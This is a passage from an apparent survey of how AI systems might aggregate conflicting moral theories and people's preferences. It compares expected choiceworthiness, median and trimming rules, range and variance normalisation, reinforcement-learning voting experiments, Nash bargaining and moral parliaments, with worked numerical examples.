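Szabo and colleagues admit the main drawback of the highest median: a theory with more than half of the credence determines the choice alone, however much is at stake according to the others. If the robot's credence were 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in deontology, the medians would still be −1 and −2 and it would still go left. *Moral Uncertainty* argues for trade-offs using cases like this, where a choice is only slightly more likely to be right than gravely wrong, and calls such choices morally reckless.

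Szabo and colleagues conclude that avoiding fanaticism makes a rule less sensitive to the stakes. They suggest a compromise that trims a moderate share, but don't say how large it should be. With k = 0.1, a theory with 9 per cent of the credence has no influence whenever its values are the most extreme, which is when MEC would give it the most influence. The rule treats a theory that correctly identifies a disaster the same way as one with unfounded extreme values.

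### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a problem that can arise without any doubt about morality. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can choose between two charities. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so it favours the research however small the chance. The same reasoning applies to a finite number of lives if that number is large enough.

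This donor may be certain which moral theory is true and unsure only about physics, whereas Doug knows exactly what his lie would do. A remedy for one problem may therefore not solve the other. Suppose an AI system has a credence of 0.99 in a theory that adds up everyone's welfare and multiplies it by probability. The highest median would follow that theory exactly, so the system would fund the positronium research.

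Several philosophers argue that some fanaticism of this kind is hard to avoid. In one of Wilkinson's arguments, it seems reasonable to trade a guaranteed benefit for a 99 per cent chance of something enormously better, and then to trade that gamble for a slightly smaller chance of something enormously better again. If each trade cuts the chance by 1 per cent of its current value, 1,375 trades bring it below one in a million. Each gamble is better than the one before, so it seems that the last must be better than the original guarantee.

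Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, conclude that every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, giving up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. It can be timid, refusing at some point to accept a slightly lower chance of success for any gain, however large. Or it can deny that if prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

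Timidity is the natural choice for an opponent of fanaticism. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, so that even an infinite number of happy lives can add only a limited amount. Wilkinson's "Indology objection" targets such opponents. Suppose the donor is also unsure how much value the universe already contains, perhaps because nobody knows how happy people were in ancient India. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky charity gives a better chance of reaching any given total of value, so the donor should choose it. But an opponent of fanaticism who learned the actual amount, whatever it turned out to be, would supposedly go back to the safe charity.

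An opponent who limits utility can deny this last step, because on that view the importance of an extra benefit depends on how much value already exists. The donor then has a reason to study ancient India before choosing between two charities that cannot affect it. This result is awkward, but arguably less so than letting someone die of malaria for a one-in-a-googol chance of success.

Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* gives a more general argument. It argues against the view that a large enough improvement in every possible outcome is always better than moving a small enough amount of probability from one outcome to another, however bad the first outcome and however good the second. In a simplified case, there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, each worth 0. A trade makes one of them worse by 10,000 and all the others better by 1. Someone who always accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk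 for a near-certain small gain will take the trade. If they take a similar trade for each outcome in turn, every outcome gains 999 and loses 10,000, ending at −9,001. They are then certain to be worse off, even though each trade seemed to be an improvement.

Tarsney does not take this as proof that people must be fanatics. He describes a middle position, which he calls permissivism, on which some long-shot gambles are neither required nor forbidden. It is more modest than either alternative but gives a designer little guidance, because an AI system still has to either take such a gamble or decline it.

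### Can MEC borrow a solution?

These arguments matter for moral uncertainty because MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hope to borrow a solution to fanaticism from decisions under uncertainty about ordinary facts. Baker tests the main candidates and finds that none transfers easily.

One possible way to avoid fanaticism is to assume that every moral theory has an upper limit on what can be at stake, but some credible theories have no such limit. If welfare matters, another orphan's welfare matters just as much when many orphans already exist. Someone who is unsure about morality can't rule out all of these theories in advance.

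Another candidate limits the stakes after the theories have assigned their values. Suppose a moderate theory has a credence of 0.99999 and gives two acts the values 10 and 5. A fanatical theory, with a credence of 0.00001, gives them 5 and 1,000,000. MEC favours the second act, whose expected value is about 15, over the first, whose expected value is about 10. Baker passes each value x through the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small values but never exceeds 100. The first act now wins by about 10 to 5.

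The same function fails when the stakes are high on both sides. Suppose one act is worth 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49, and another is worth 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51. The function reduces both values to almost exactly 100, so the second act wins by 51 to 49, although the first act's theory gives it ten times the value. A higher cap would fix this case, but the problem would recur near the new cap. Capping the stakes therefore brings back majority rule among theories whose stakes are all near the cap.

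A person could also try to exclude theories they know to be false. That may work against a mugger who promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet, because the story is outlandish. It works less well against amplified versions of respectable theories. An amplified version ranks acts exactly as the original does and is no more complicated, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that the stakes are not a million times higher.

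Baker concludes that fanaticism makes MEC much less plausible than its rivals, which include following the theory with the highest credence and using a moral parliament, where imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of the theories. But someone who rejects MEC may still have some credence that it is correct, and then the same problem arises when they weigh MEC against other rules. If a theory puts infinite value at stake, MEC makes the choice infinitely important, whereas a rule that caps the stakes makes it only moderately important.

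*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, an online essay by Bentham's Bulldog (2025), argues on similar grounds that people who are fairly sure fanaticism is false should still act like fanatics. The argument weighs views about risk by multiplying credence by stakes, a method that opponents of fanaticism reject. Baker raises, but does not endorse, the possibility that there is no higher-order rule and that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure which one it is. That would block the regress, but it is of little use to an engineer who does not know which theory is correct.

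### From theories to people

The four theorems also apply to groups of people, since the proofs do not depend on what the weights mean. If a person's share of the population replaces the credence in a theory, MEC becomes the average of everyone's utilities, which ranks options the same way as their sum. The sum is therefore Pascalian. A group of any size could decide for everyone if its utilities were extreme enough, whatever the other people want.

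This result requires that utilities have no upper or lower limit. If everyone's utilities were limited to between 0 and 1, a group of 1 per cent could override the rest only if the rest lost less than 1/99 of a unit on average. Under Szabo and colleagues' definition, the sum of such utilities would not be fanatical for any k, but a large minority with strong preferences could still outweigh a majority with weak ones. The definition therefore does not distinguish this rule from the highest median, which ignores any minority when the rest agree.

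It is less clear that the reasons for choosing a rule carry over. Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory, so the robot's 1 per cent is partly a count of people. In most of the philosophical literature, that figure would instead be the probability that deontology is true. If 99 per cent of a city's residents reject deontology, that may be a good democratic reason for the robot to go left, but it is weak evidence that deontology is false.

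People also have a claim to fair treatment that theories lack. Someone who acts against utilitarianism every day for a century at worst repeats a moral mistake, and does not wrong the theory. But 49 people who always lose to a bloc of 51 have a complaint, even if each decision produces the larger total. Ignoring 49 per cent of a population can therefore be unjust, as well as reckless in the way that ignoring a theory with 49 per cent of the credence may be. This makes the main drawback of the highest median more serious when the rule combines people's preferences.

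Extreme values also mean different things for theories and for people. Deontology's −10,000 is a claim about how wrong an act would be, and the robot is 99 per cent sure that the claim is false, so trimming it removes a possible error. A person's utility of −10,000 may record suffering that will certainly happen, and trimming it would then ignore a real victim. The case for trimming is stronger when a person's extreme number comes from a conviction about how others should live, because that conviction, like a moral theory, may be mistaken.

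Theories also differ from people in what counts as one voter. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Sophie, who has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory. Following the theory with the highest credence means following utilitarianism. She then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3, so under the same rule she should now follow the rival. There is no fact about how finely she should divide theories. People are already separate individuals, but fake accounts can cause a similar problem for an AI system that counts its users.

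People can misreport their preferences too. *Moral Uncertainty* gives no weight to a rule's resistance to strategic voting, because strategic voting does not arise among theories. When the voters are people, this resistance is an advantage of trimming. If 100 people report utilities and k is 0.1, the rule removes the report of one person who gives an option minus a million. But if 11 people coordinate to do this, the rule removes only ten of their reports, and the remaining one can be enough to defeat the option. The median resists exaggeration unless about half of the people take part, although someone whose honest rating of an option is below its median can sometimes raise the median by reporting a higher rating.

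Some people also want others to suffer, whereas no theory gains when another theory loses. None of the proofs accounts for this difference, because the rules use only the size and order of the numbers. If 51 people rate a policy of persecution at 1 and its absence at 0, and its 49 victims rate persecution at minus a million, the highest-median rule chooses persecution.

Tarsney's sequence of trades shows the losses that can result when a rule ignores extreme values. Suppose the 1,000 possible outcomes are instead 1,000 people, and each proposal takes 10,000 units from one person and gives everyone else one unit. If each person takes a turn as the loser, majority voting approves every proposal by 999 to 1, and everyone ends at −9,001. A rule that chooses the highest median would accept the first 499 proposals and reject the 500th, leaving 499 people at −9,502 and the other 501 at 499. A rule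 that maximizes the sum would reject the first proposal, because the total gain of 999 is less than the loss of 10,000.

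## Rescaling preferences to give each person an equal say

Policy C has the highest total because the one person who wants it has a utility of 1,000, in units that nobody can compare with anyone else's. One remedy is normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities to a common measure before adding them up. This preserves each person's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. But multiplying all of someone's utilities by a thousand would no longer give them an advantage, because the rescaling would divide them by a thousand again.

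### Two common scales

Range normalisation gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best option a score of 1:

range score of x = (uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ).

Variance normalisation gives everyone's scores the same spread:

variance score of x = (uᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ is the average of person i's utilities across the options, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of those utilities, the square root of their average squared distance from μᵢ. The variance is σᵢ², and rescaling makes it 1 for everyone.

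For the 100 people choosing a policy for their AI system, the range scores are as follows.

| Option | Each of the sixty | Each of thirty-nine of the forty | The remaining one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 62.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 | 75.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The variance scores add up to about 42 for A, 64 for B and −106 for C. Both methods therefore pick B, which neither majority rule nor the plain sum picks.

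However, B wins only because C is on the list. If A and B were the only options, everyone would give 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and A would win by 60 to 40. Any method of this kind amounts to majority rule when there are only two options. With C included, a person's scores for A and B can differ by less than 1. Each of the sixty places B 60 per cent of the way up from C to A, so they lose only 0.4 if B replaces A. Each of the thirty-nine rates A barely above C, so they gain 0.94 from the same change.

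Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that this dependence is unavoidable. If people's preferences are the only evidence, we can tell that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does only from how both of them compare x and y with other alternatives. A rule that uses such evidence must break Arrow's condition that the choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. They weaken that condition, mainly to let the rule respond to intensity, and prove that range normalisation followed by adding up is then the only rule that satisfies their versions of Arrow's axioms.

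### The case for variance

The main defence of variance normalisation is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord write mostly about moral theories but intend their arguments to apply to people too. They start from a "principle of equal say", which is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

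They think range normalisation violates this principle. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that sorts every act into permitted or forbidden, and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the person's family. The absolutist theory puts telling the truth at the top of its scale and lying at the bottom. On the utilitarian theory, saving a family of four makes a difference of only about four parts in twenty billion of the scale. Range normalisation makes the two scales equally long, so it implies that the person should tell the truth and let the family die. Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's advantage, because a theory that puts many options at each end of its scale has a large variance relative to its range.

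The first of two more formal arguments treats a person's utilities for three options as the coordinates of a point in space. Someone who is indifferent between all three lies on the line where the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the choice. Distance from that line is a natural measure of influence, and straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities. Other ways of measuring distance support other methods, including range normalisation, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not rest their case on geometry alone.

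Their other argument concerns voting power. Suppose a person gets slightly more say, and nobody knows anything about what the others want. If two options differ by d in the person's rescaled utility, the chance that the extra say changes the decision between them is proportional to d, and the person gains d when it does. The expected gain is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Giving everyone the same variance gives everyone the same expected gain from a little more say.

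This elegant result measures the gain in rescaled units, so it does not show that two people benefit equally in any other sense. Equal voting power also does not guarantee that everyone benefits from taking part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that variance normalisation can leave one party expecting to lose from a compromise, and takes this as a reason to look for other weights.

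MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also distinguish narrow methods, which rescale within each decision, from broad methods, which rescale once across all the decisions someone might face. Narrow methods can produce cycles, since they reduce every choice between two options to a majority vote. They also treat every decision as equally important to everyone, whereas a broad method allows a lie to matter a great deal under Kant's ethics and hardly at all under utilitarianism. But broad methods are much harder to apply, because someone has to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options.

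### Agents trained on several moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned these ideas into training methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Their agents had a separate reward for each moral theory and had to compromise between them. Maximising expected choiceworthiness was unsuitable because multiplying one theory's values by ten changed the agents' behaviour, even though that theory's preferences stayed the same.

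In Nash voting, each theory receives an equal budget of votes. At every step it uses some of them for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each theory is in effect a separate learner trained to maximize value as that theory defines it. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium and differs from the Nash bargaining solution.

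In variance voting, the system calculates each theory's votes. It estimates how good each action is according to the theory, given how the agent will behave afterwards, and divides by the theory's standard deviation. The variance is averaged over all the situations the agent meets, which makes the method broad. Ecoffet and Lehman show that a theory voting with a budget casts the same votes as in variance voting if it spends the whole budget, theories must vote according to their real preferences, votes have a quadratic cost, and the sequence of situations is fixed.

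The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch to send it towards one bystander. X varied from 1 to 10. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes, so doing nothing is always the best choice under deontology.

Nash voting was completely insensitive to the stakes in this problem, so the agent chose the action favoured by the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track. With only one decision to make, each theory used its whole voting budget on its favourite action, much as people exaggerate when an AI system caps the numbers they can report. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, without revealing the stakes of the second in advance, the theories learned to save votes if the first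 mattered little, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision because its rescaling was averaged across dilemmas. Rescaling within one two-option dilemma would again have reduced it to a majority vote. In a simplified version with one step and equal credence in both theories, variance voting flips the switch once X is above about six.

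In a second experiment, the agent could do nothing and let the trolley hit X people, push a large man in front of it, or, as a compromise, divert it towards two people.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but under utilitarianism it is nearly as good as pushing, and under deontology it avoids the worst outcome. Variance voting chose this compromise when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. Nash voting never chose it, except occasionally when the theories had been trained without information about which opponent they would face. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason Nash voting otherwise failed to compromise.

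In a third experiment, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, valued at −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never triggered it, but having the option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. Most of utilitarianism's influence now went toward opposing doomsday, which left little for saving the people on the track. In the simplified version, the threshold for flipping the switch rises from about six people to about 32, more than the track ever held. Nash voting did not have this weakness.

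Ecoffet and Lehman also considered drawing a theory at random, which is equivalent to randomised dictatorship. They object that if a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever has 0.1 per cent of the credence, an agent that draws a new theory at every step will eventually do so. The chance of this happening within 1,000 draws is 63 per cent. This is a serious objection to repeated lotteries over irreversible actions, but not over routine ones.

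The experiments show how the rules behave in dilemmas built to expose their flaws, so they give little evidence of how often those flaws would appear elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the values by hand, ran each variant once, and often found Nash voting unstable. When training did not settle, they picked the result they judged closest to an equilibrium.

### What later work has added

Several later papers address what Ecoffet and Lehman fixed by hand. *MORAL* (2022) objects that sequential voting requires someone to encode each value explicitly. Its method learns several reward functions from demonstrations, then learns from people's preferences how to combine them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping values as separate rewards and selecting only behaviour that reaches a minimum on each. A gain on one value then could not make up for falling below the minimum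 on another. Gains and losses above the minimums could still offset each other, and someone has to set the minimums.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) studies systems that adjust credences to the situation. It proves that if the context can change the credences arbitrarily, a class of rules can rank an act above an alternative that every theory prefers. Variance voting with fixed credences avoids this within a single decision. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can still recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any credence in. Szabo and colleagues assume a common scale and instead change the averaging step, either trimming extreme values or taking the median.

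Rescaling also appears in applied work. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a person's values as a list of weights and fixes the scale by making either the weights add up to 1 or the list, treated as a vector, have length 1. The choice is harmless when learning one person's preferences, but it would matter if someone then added up several people's weights. On the first scale, a person who cares about two features equally has weights of (0.5, 0.5), which form a vector of length 0.71, while a person who cares about only one feature has a vector of length 1.

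### A person who wants exactly one thing

Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that variance normalisation, which is meant to stop one person from outvoting everyone else, can let one person do so when an AI system is powerful enough to choose among an enormous number of outcomes. He imagines Bob, who gives one option the highest possible utility and every other option the lowest.

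Let there be m options, and let Bob's utilities be 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. His average utility is 1/m. His variance is (1/m) × (1 − 1/m) = (m − 1)/m², so his standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. The variance score of his favourite is therefore

(1 − 1/m) ÷ (√(m − 1)/m) = √(m − 1).

With three options this is √2, or about 1.41, almost exactly the score that the one person gives to C, but it grows without limit as options are added. Bob is indifferent between nearly all of the options, so the variance of his scores is tiny, and rescaling magnifies the one difference he cares about.

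Suppose that 8 billion other people have preferences spread evenly between their worst and best options. Their variance scores run from −√3 to √3, a range of about 3.46. In the worst case for Bob, they all rank his favourite last and the same option first. Replacing their favourite with his lowers their total score by 8 × 10⁹ × 3.46, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁰. Bob's score rises by about √m, so his favourite wins once m exceeds roughly 8 × 10²⁰. In a group of 100, about 118,000 options would be enough.

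A list of possible futures could easily contain 8 × 10²⁰ options, since seventy independent yes-or-no details produce more combinations than that. Cederborg suggests that the relevant options may be designs for a successor AI. An ordinary person would find a great many of these nearly ideal and a great many nearly as bad as possible, whereas Bob accepts only one. The method then selects Bob's option, even if everyone else regards it as the worst possible outcome.

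Few people, if any, have preferences like Bob's. He would be indifferent between a world that matched his wishes in every detail but one and a world of universal torture. Cederborg assumes that the AI system reads everyone's preferences perfectly, so the example requires someone who really has these preferences. A system that relied on reports would be easier to exploit, because anyone could claim to be like Bob. If everyone did, each claim would carry the same weight, and the option ranked first by the most people would win.

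### Which options count

The derivation counts every option equally, however small the differences between them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead weight each option by its prior probability, which is how likely it was to come up before the decision-maker had any evidence. If Bob's favourite has a prior probability of q, its score is √((1 − q)/q), which equals √(m − 1) when q is 1/m.

This helps only if q is not too small. If a designer sorted all outcomes into 1,000 equally likely kinds and Bob wanted one of them, he would score about 32, enough to outvote nine people who opposed him as strongly as the scale allows. If the prior covered every detailed future separately, Bob's exact favourite would have a tiny probability and he would win as before. Whether Bob rules the world or merely has too much influence would therefore depend on how the designer described the options, and the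 designer could not use anyone's preferences to choose the description.

The problem also arises without anyone like Bob. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay by a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that copying an option can change the variance. Suppose the 100 people's list includes B four times, under four names. Under variance normalisation with equal weight on each entry, A now beats B. Most entries are now equally good for each person, and because of the differences that remain, the sixty's spread shrinks more than the thirty-nine's. A follow-up, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, adds that weighting the options makes this less worrying, since the four copies could share the original's weight.

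Irrelevant details are harder to remove. A plan that may vary with the colour of a proposal's ink counts as a different option from one that may not, even if nobody cares about ink. Such plans mix good and bad choices, so allowing them makes the plans differ less in value and lowers the variance.

Range normalisation avoids all of these problems. Copies and irrelevant details do not change anyone's best or worst option, and Bob's favourite scores 1 however long the list is. One person who opposed it just as strongly would cancel out his preference. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes range normalisation as the crudest of the methods but says it has the best formal properties.

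But its two fixed points can be options that nobody would choose. Suppose the 100 people's list includes a policy D, which gives each of the sixty 0.5 units and ruins each of the forty, with a utility of −991. The thirty-nine's preference for B over A now counts for 0.008 each instead of 0.94, because their scale has to stretch down to D. The sixty's preference for A still counts for 0.4 each. A wins by about 99 to 75.5. The forty lose the choice between A and B because they have so much to fear from D, and anyone who controls the list can cause this by adding D. Variance normalisation has the same flaw, as the doomsday experiment showed.

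A list of everything a powerful AI system could do would contain horrors for almost everybody, so ordinary losses would take up little of most people's range. Suppose that losing a job lowers each of 99 people by a thousandth of their range, while one absolutist rates every option either 0 or 1. If the absolutist's cause requires those 99 people to lose their jobs, they lose 0.099 in total and the absolutist gains 1. Range normalisation therefore prevents one person from overriding a large group only when the group's losses are large compared with the worst things on the list. A commenter on the essay proposes making one dollar worth the same to everyone instead, so that remote possibilities would not drive decisions, but this would give enormous weight to someone who didn't care about money.

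### Equal scales and unequal stakes

Rescaling removes real differences in how much people have at stake, which is an objection to the whole approach even if the list of options is perfect. If all the utilities of the forty are divided by 100, each of them gains only 0.08 units when B replaces A. The sum then favours A, by 180.4 to 123.6, but both kinds of normalisation still pick B, with exactly the same scores as before. The protection they gave the forty therefore never depended on the eight units that each stood to lose.

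Rescaling gives the person who wants C one point out of a hundred, whatever the reason for the 1,000. That seems about right if the number reflects an artefact of the scale or a conviction about how others should live. But if C would end years of agony, the other 99 people can still outvote it to keep something trivial. The same rescaling that limits fanatical influence here therefore also permits a tyranny of the majority.

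MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that true stakes may differ, and describe several purposes for normalisation. It could be a claim about how utilities really compare, a rule of fairness that deliberately reduces the influence of a utility monster, or a convention for reaching an equitable agreement where no true comparison exists. It is very hard to believe that people's utilities really have equal scales. The convention is more attractive, but its appeal depends on how far utilities can be compared between people, and there are alternatives. *Fair Utilitarianism* treats the 0-to-1 scale as one of several proposals for measuring utilities, and *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* argues that the smallest noticeable differences, which Ng also uses, can make comparisons between people meaningful.

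Fairness is the best of these defences, and it is stronger for people than for theories, because a theory can't be treated unfairly. People who disagree about how to live together may owe each other an equal say. A broad method would also let them use that say where it matters most to them, so the result would still partly reflect how much they have at stake. But it fixes each person's total say, so someone who needs an AI system in order to speak, and for whom nearly every decision about it is important, would have no more say overall than someone who uses it to choose films.

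## Bargaining, parliaments and the power of those who would harm others

A rule that adds up utilities, rescaled or not, can leave people worse off than if they had not taken part. If an AI system adopts policy B because B has the largest rescaled total, the sixty people who preferred A lose, whereas in a negotiation they could refuse or ask for something in return. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies what people should agree on when they could all gain by cooperating but want different agreements. It compares how each person would fare under an agreement with how they would fare without one.

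### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard answer in 1950. Let dᵢ be person i's utility if the talks fail. Together, these utilities form the disagreement point, and nobody has to accept an option that leaves them below it. Among the remaining options, which include lotteries, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

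Choosing the option with the largest product of people's gains requires no interpersonal comparisons of utility, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the choice the same. The rule also favours even splits, since gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have a product of 9. Moore and colleagues call this way of compromising contractualist, and when the product and the sum favoured different options, most of their participants' answers matched the product.

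*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral theories as the bargainers. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. If the bargainers are instead groups of like-minded people, each group's share of the population can replace credence as the exponent. Maximising this weighted product is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Multiplying a gain by a given factor always adds the same amount to its logarithm, so raising a party's gain from 1 to 1,000 counts no more than raising it from 0.001 to 1. The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, which protects parties who would otherwise get almost nothing.

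In one of their examples, three options have values of 1, 0.7 and 0 under one theory, and 0, 0.7 and 1 under another. If disagreement has a value of 0 under both theories, the Nash solution and a credence-weighted sum both select the middle option, a compromise, whenever each theory has a credence between 0.3 and 0.7. The two rules differ when one theory has much more credence than the other. At credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum selects the option that the leading theory values most. The Nash solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of that option and a two-thirds chance of the compromise, so the expected value under the weaker theory is still 0.47.

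If there are only two options, and each side gets the value of the option it likes less if bargaining fails, the Nash solution gives each option a probability equal to the share of credence or people behind it. A bloc of 51 per cent would then win 51 per cent of the time instead of always.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two drawbacks to bargaining. One concerns a donor who wants to split a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure which matters more. If value rises in proportion to spending, bargaining makes him indifferent between splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Few people who want to split their donations would be happy with the coin toss.

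The other drawback is that the result depends on how a designer divides up decisions. For example, Jenny is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or work to prevent human extinction. Each choice matters a great deal under one theory and only slightly under the other. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she bargains over them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

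An earlier version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version treats the comparison as an open question. The case for bargaining seems stronger for groups of people because people, unlike moral theories, have a claim to fair treatment.

### What happens without an agreement

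When a union negotiates with an employer, both sides have some idea of what a strike would cost. Moral theories do not really negotiate, so there is no fact about what they would do if talks failed. Much the same is true of the 100 people sharing an AI system, because its designer decides what happens if they disagree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points. Each party could get its worst option, a randomly chosen party could dictate the outcome, or the AI system could do nothing.

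Suppose disagreement gives each of the 100 people their worst option. Policy A then gives no gain to the one person who wants C, and C gives no gain to the other 99. Both policies therefore have a product of gains of zero, so B wins. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is B with about 96 per cent probability, A with 4 per cent and C with 0.2 per cent. This protects the forty without letting the one person decide.

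However, the forty lose this protection when the ruinous policy D is added, as they did under range normalisation. Their disagreement utility falls to −991, and A wins. When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify each party's worst outcome, they prefer to ignore any option that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody. D is such an option, since C is at least as good for everyone and better for the forty. But this would not work if somebody wanted the forty to be ruined.

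The disagreement point also determines whether bargaining is fanatical. Suppose theory 1 has a credence of p₁ and prefers option a, while theory 2 has a much smaller credence of p₂ and prefers option b. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is b, with certainty, when

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) / (u₁(b) − d₁)] × [(u₂(b) − d₂) / (u₂(b) − u₂(a))].

If disagreement is at least as good as a according to theory 2, the last fraction is at most 1. With credences of 0.99 in theory 1 and 0.01 in theory 2, theory 2 then wins outright if, according to theory 1, the gain from moving from disagreement to b is more than 99 times the loss from moving from a to b. Multiplying theory 2's stakes by a million makes no difference, because the factor cancels. The risk of fanaticism comes instead from how bad disagreement would be according to theory 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider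 bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but not immune to it.

### A parliament of moral theories

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a less formal kind of bargaining that he had developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates trade support across issues and then vote. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would concede every other issue to get this.

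If the delegates knew that the largest bloc would win, the egoists would have no reason to trade. In Bostrom's model, the delegates therefore act as if an option with 10 per cent of the votes had a 10 per cent chance of winning. They do not know that the option with the most votes always wins. This arrangement gives small groups something to bargain with, without the risk of choosing an unpopular option at random.

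Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, argue that a moral parliament resists the tyranny of the majority. They also think it avoids fanaticism, since a theory's number of delegates depends on its credence and does not increase if the theory treats everything as important. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates count only human welfare and want the pie. Thirty also count the welfare of pigs but not clams, ten count both, and twenty represent a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

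This outcome is less certain than it sounds. The curry is the worst option for the forty delegates who want the pie, so they would need something in return, perhaps in a different decision. The same problem arises with policies A, B and C, because the sixty lose if they switch any votes to B and the forty have nothing to offer them. No group of delegates can benefit all its members by changing its votes, so A wins with 60 votes. The pretence of a lottery protects a minority only when the majority wants something the minority can give, or fears something it might do.

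Considering more decisions at once gives the parliament more opportunities to trade, but Newberry and Ord accept that nobody could consider a lifetime of decisions at once. If the parliament takes them separately, its choices can form a cycle or add up to a plan that is worse than another according to every theory. They link this defect to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism, citing Beckstead's argument that a theory of uncertainty must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in this way.

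### From moral theories to people

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, proposes bargaining as a way to decide what AI systems should aim for when people disagree about values. Some AI ethicists want systems to follow the decisions of an actual or simulated moral parliament. Others want them to maximise expected choiceworthiness across society, weighting each moral view by its support. Lloyd argues that both approaches can miss attractive compromises.

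Suppose option P gives two groups 10 and 1, Q gives them 1 and 10, and R gives them 5 each. A simple majority vote gives the larger group its favourite. A weighted sum never selects R, because with weights that add up to 1, R scores 5 and either P or Q scores at least 5.5. If disagreement is worth 0 to both groups, R has a Nash product of 25, and P and Q each have 10. This supports Lloyd's view only if one of the three options must be chosen. A fair coin toss between P and Q is worth 5.5 to each group, so a bargainer who accepts lotteries would prefer the toss to R. Bargaining has a clearer advantage when one group is much larger, because a weighted sum may then give the smaller group nothing.

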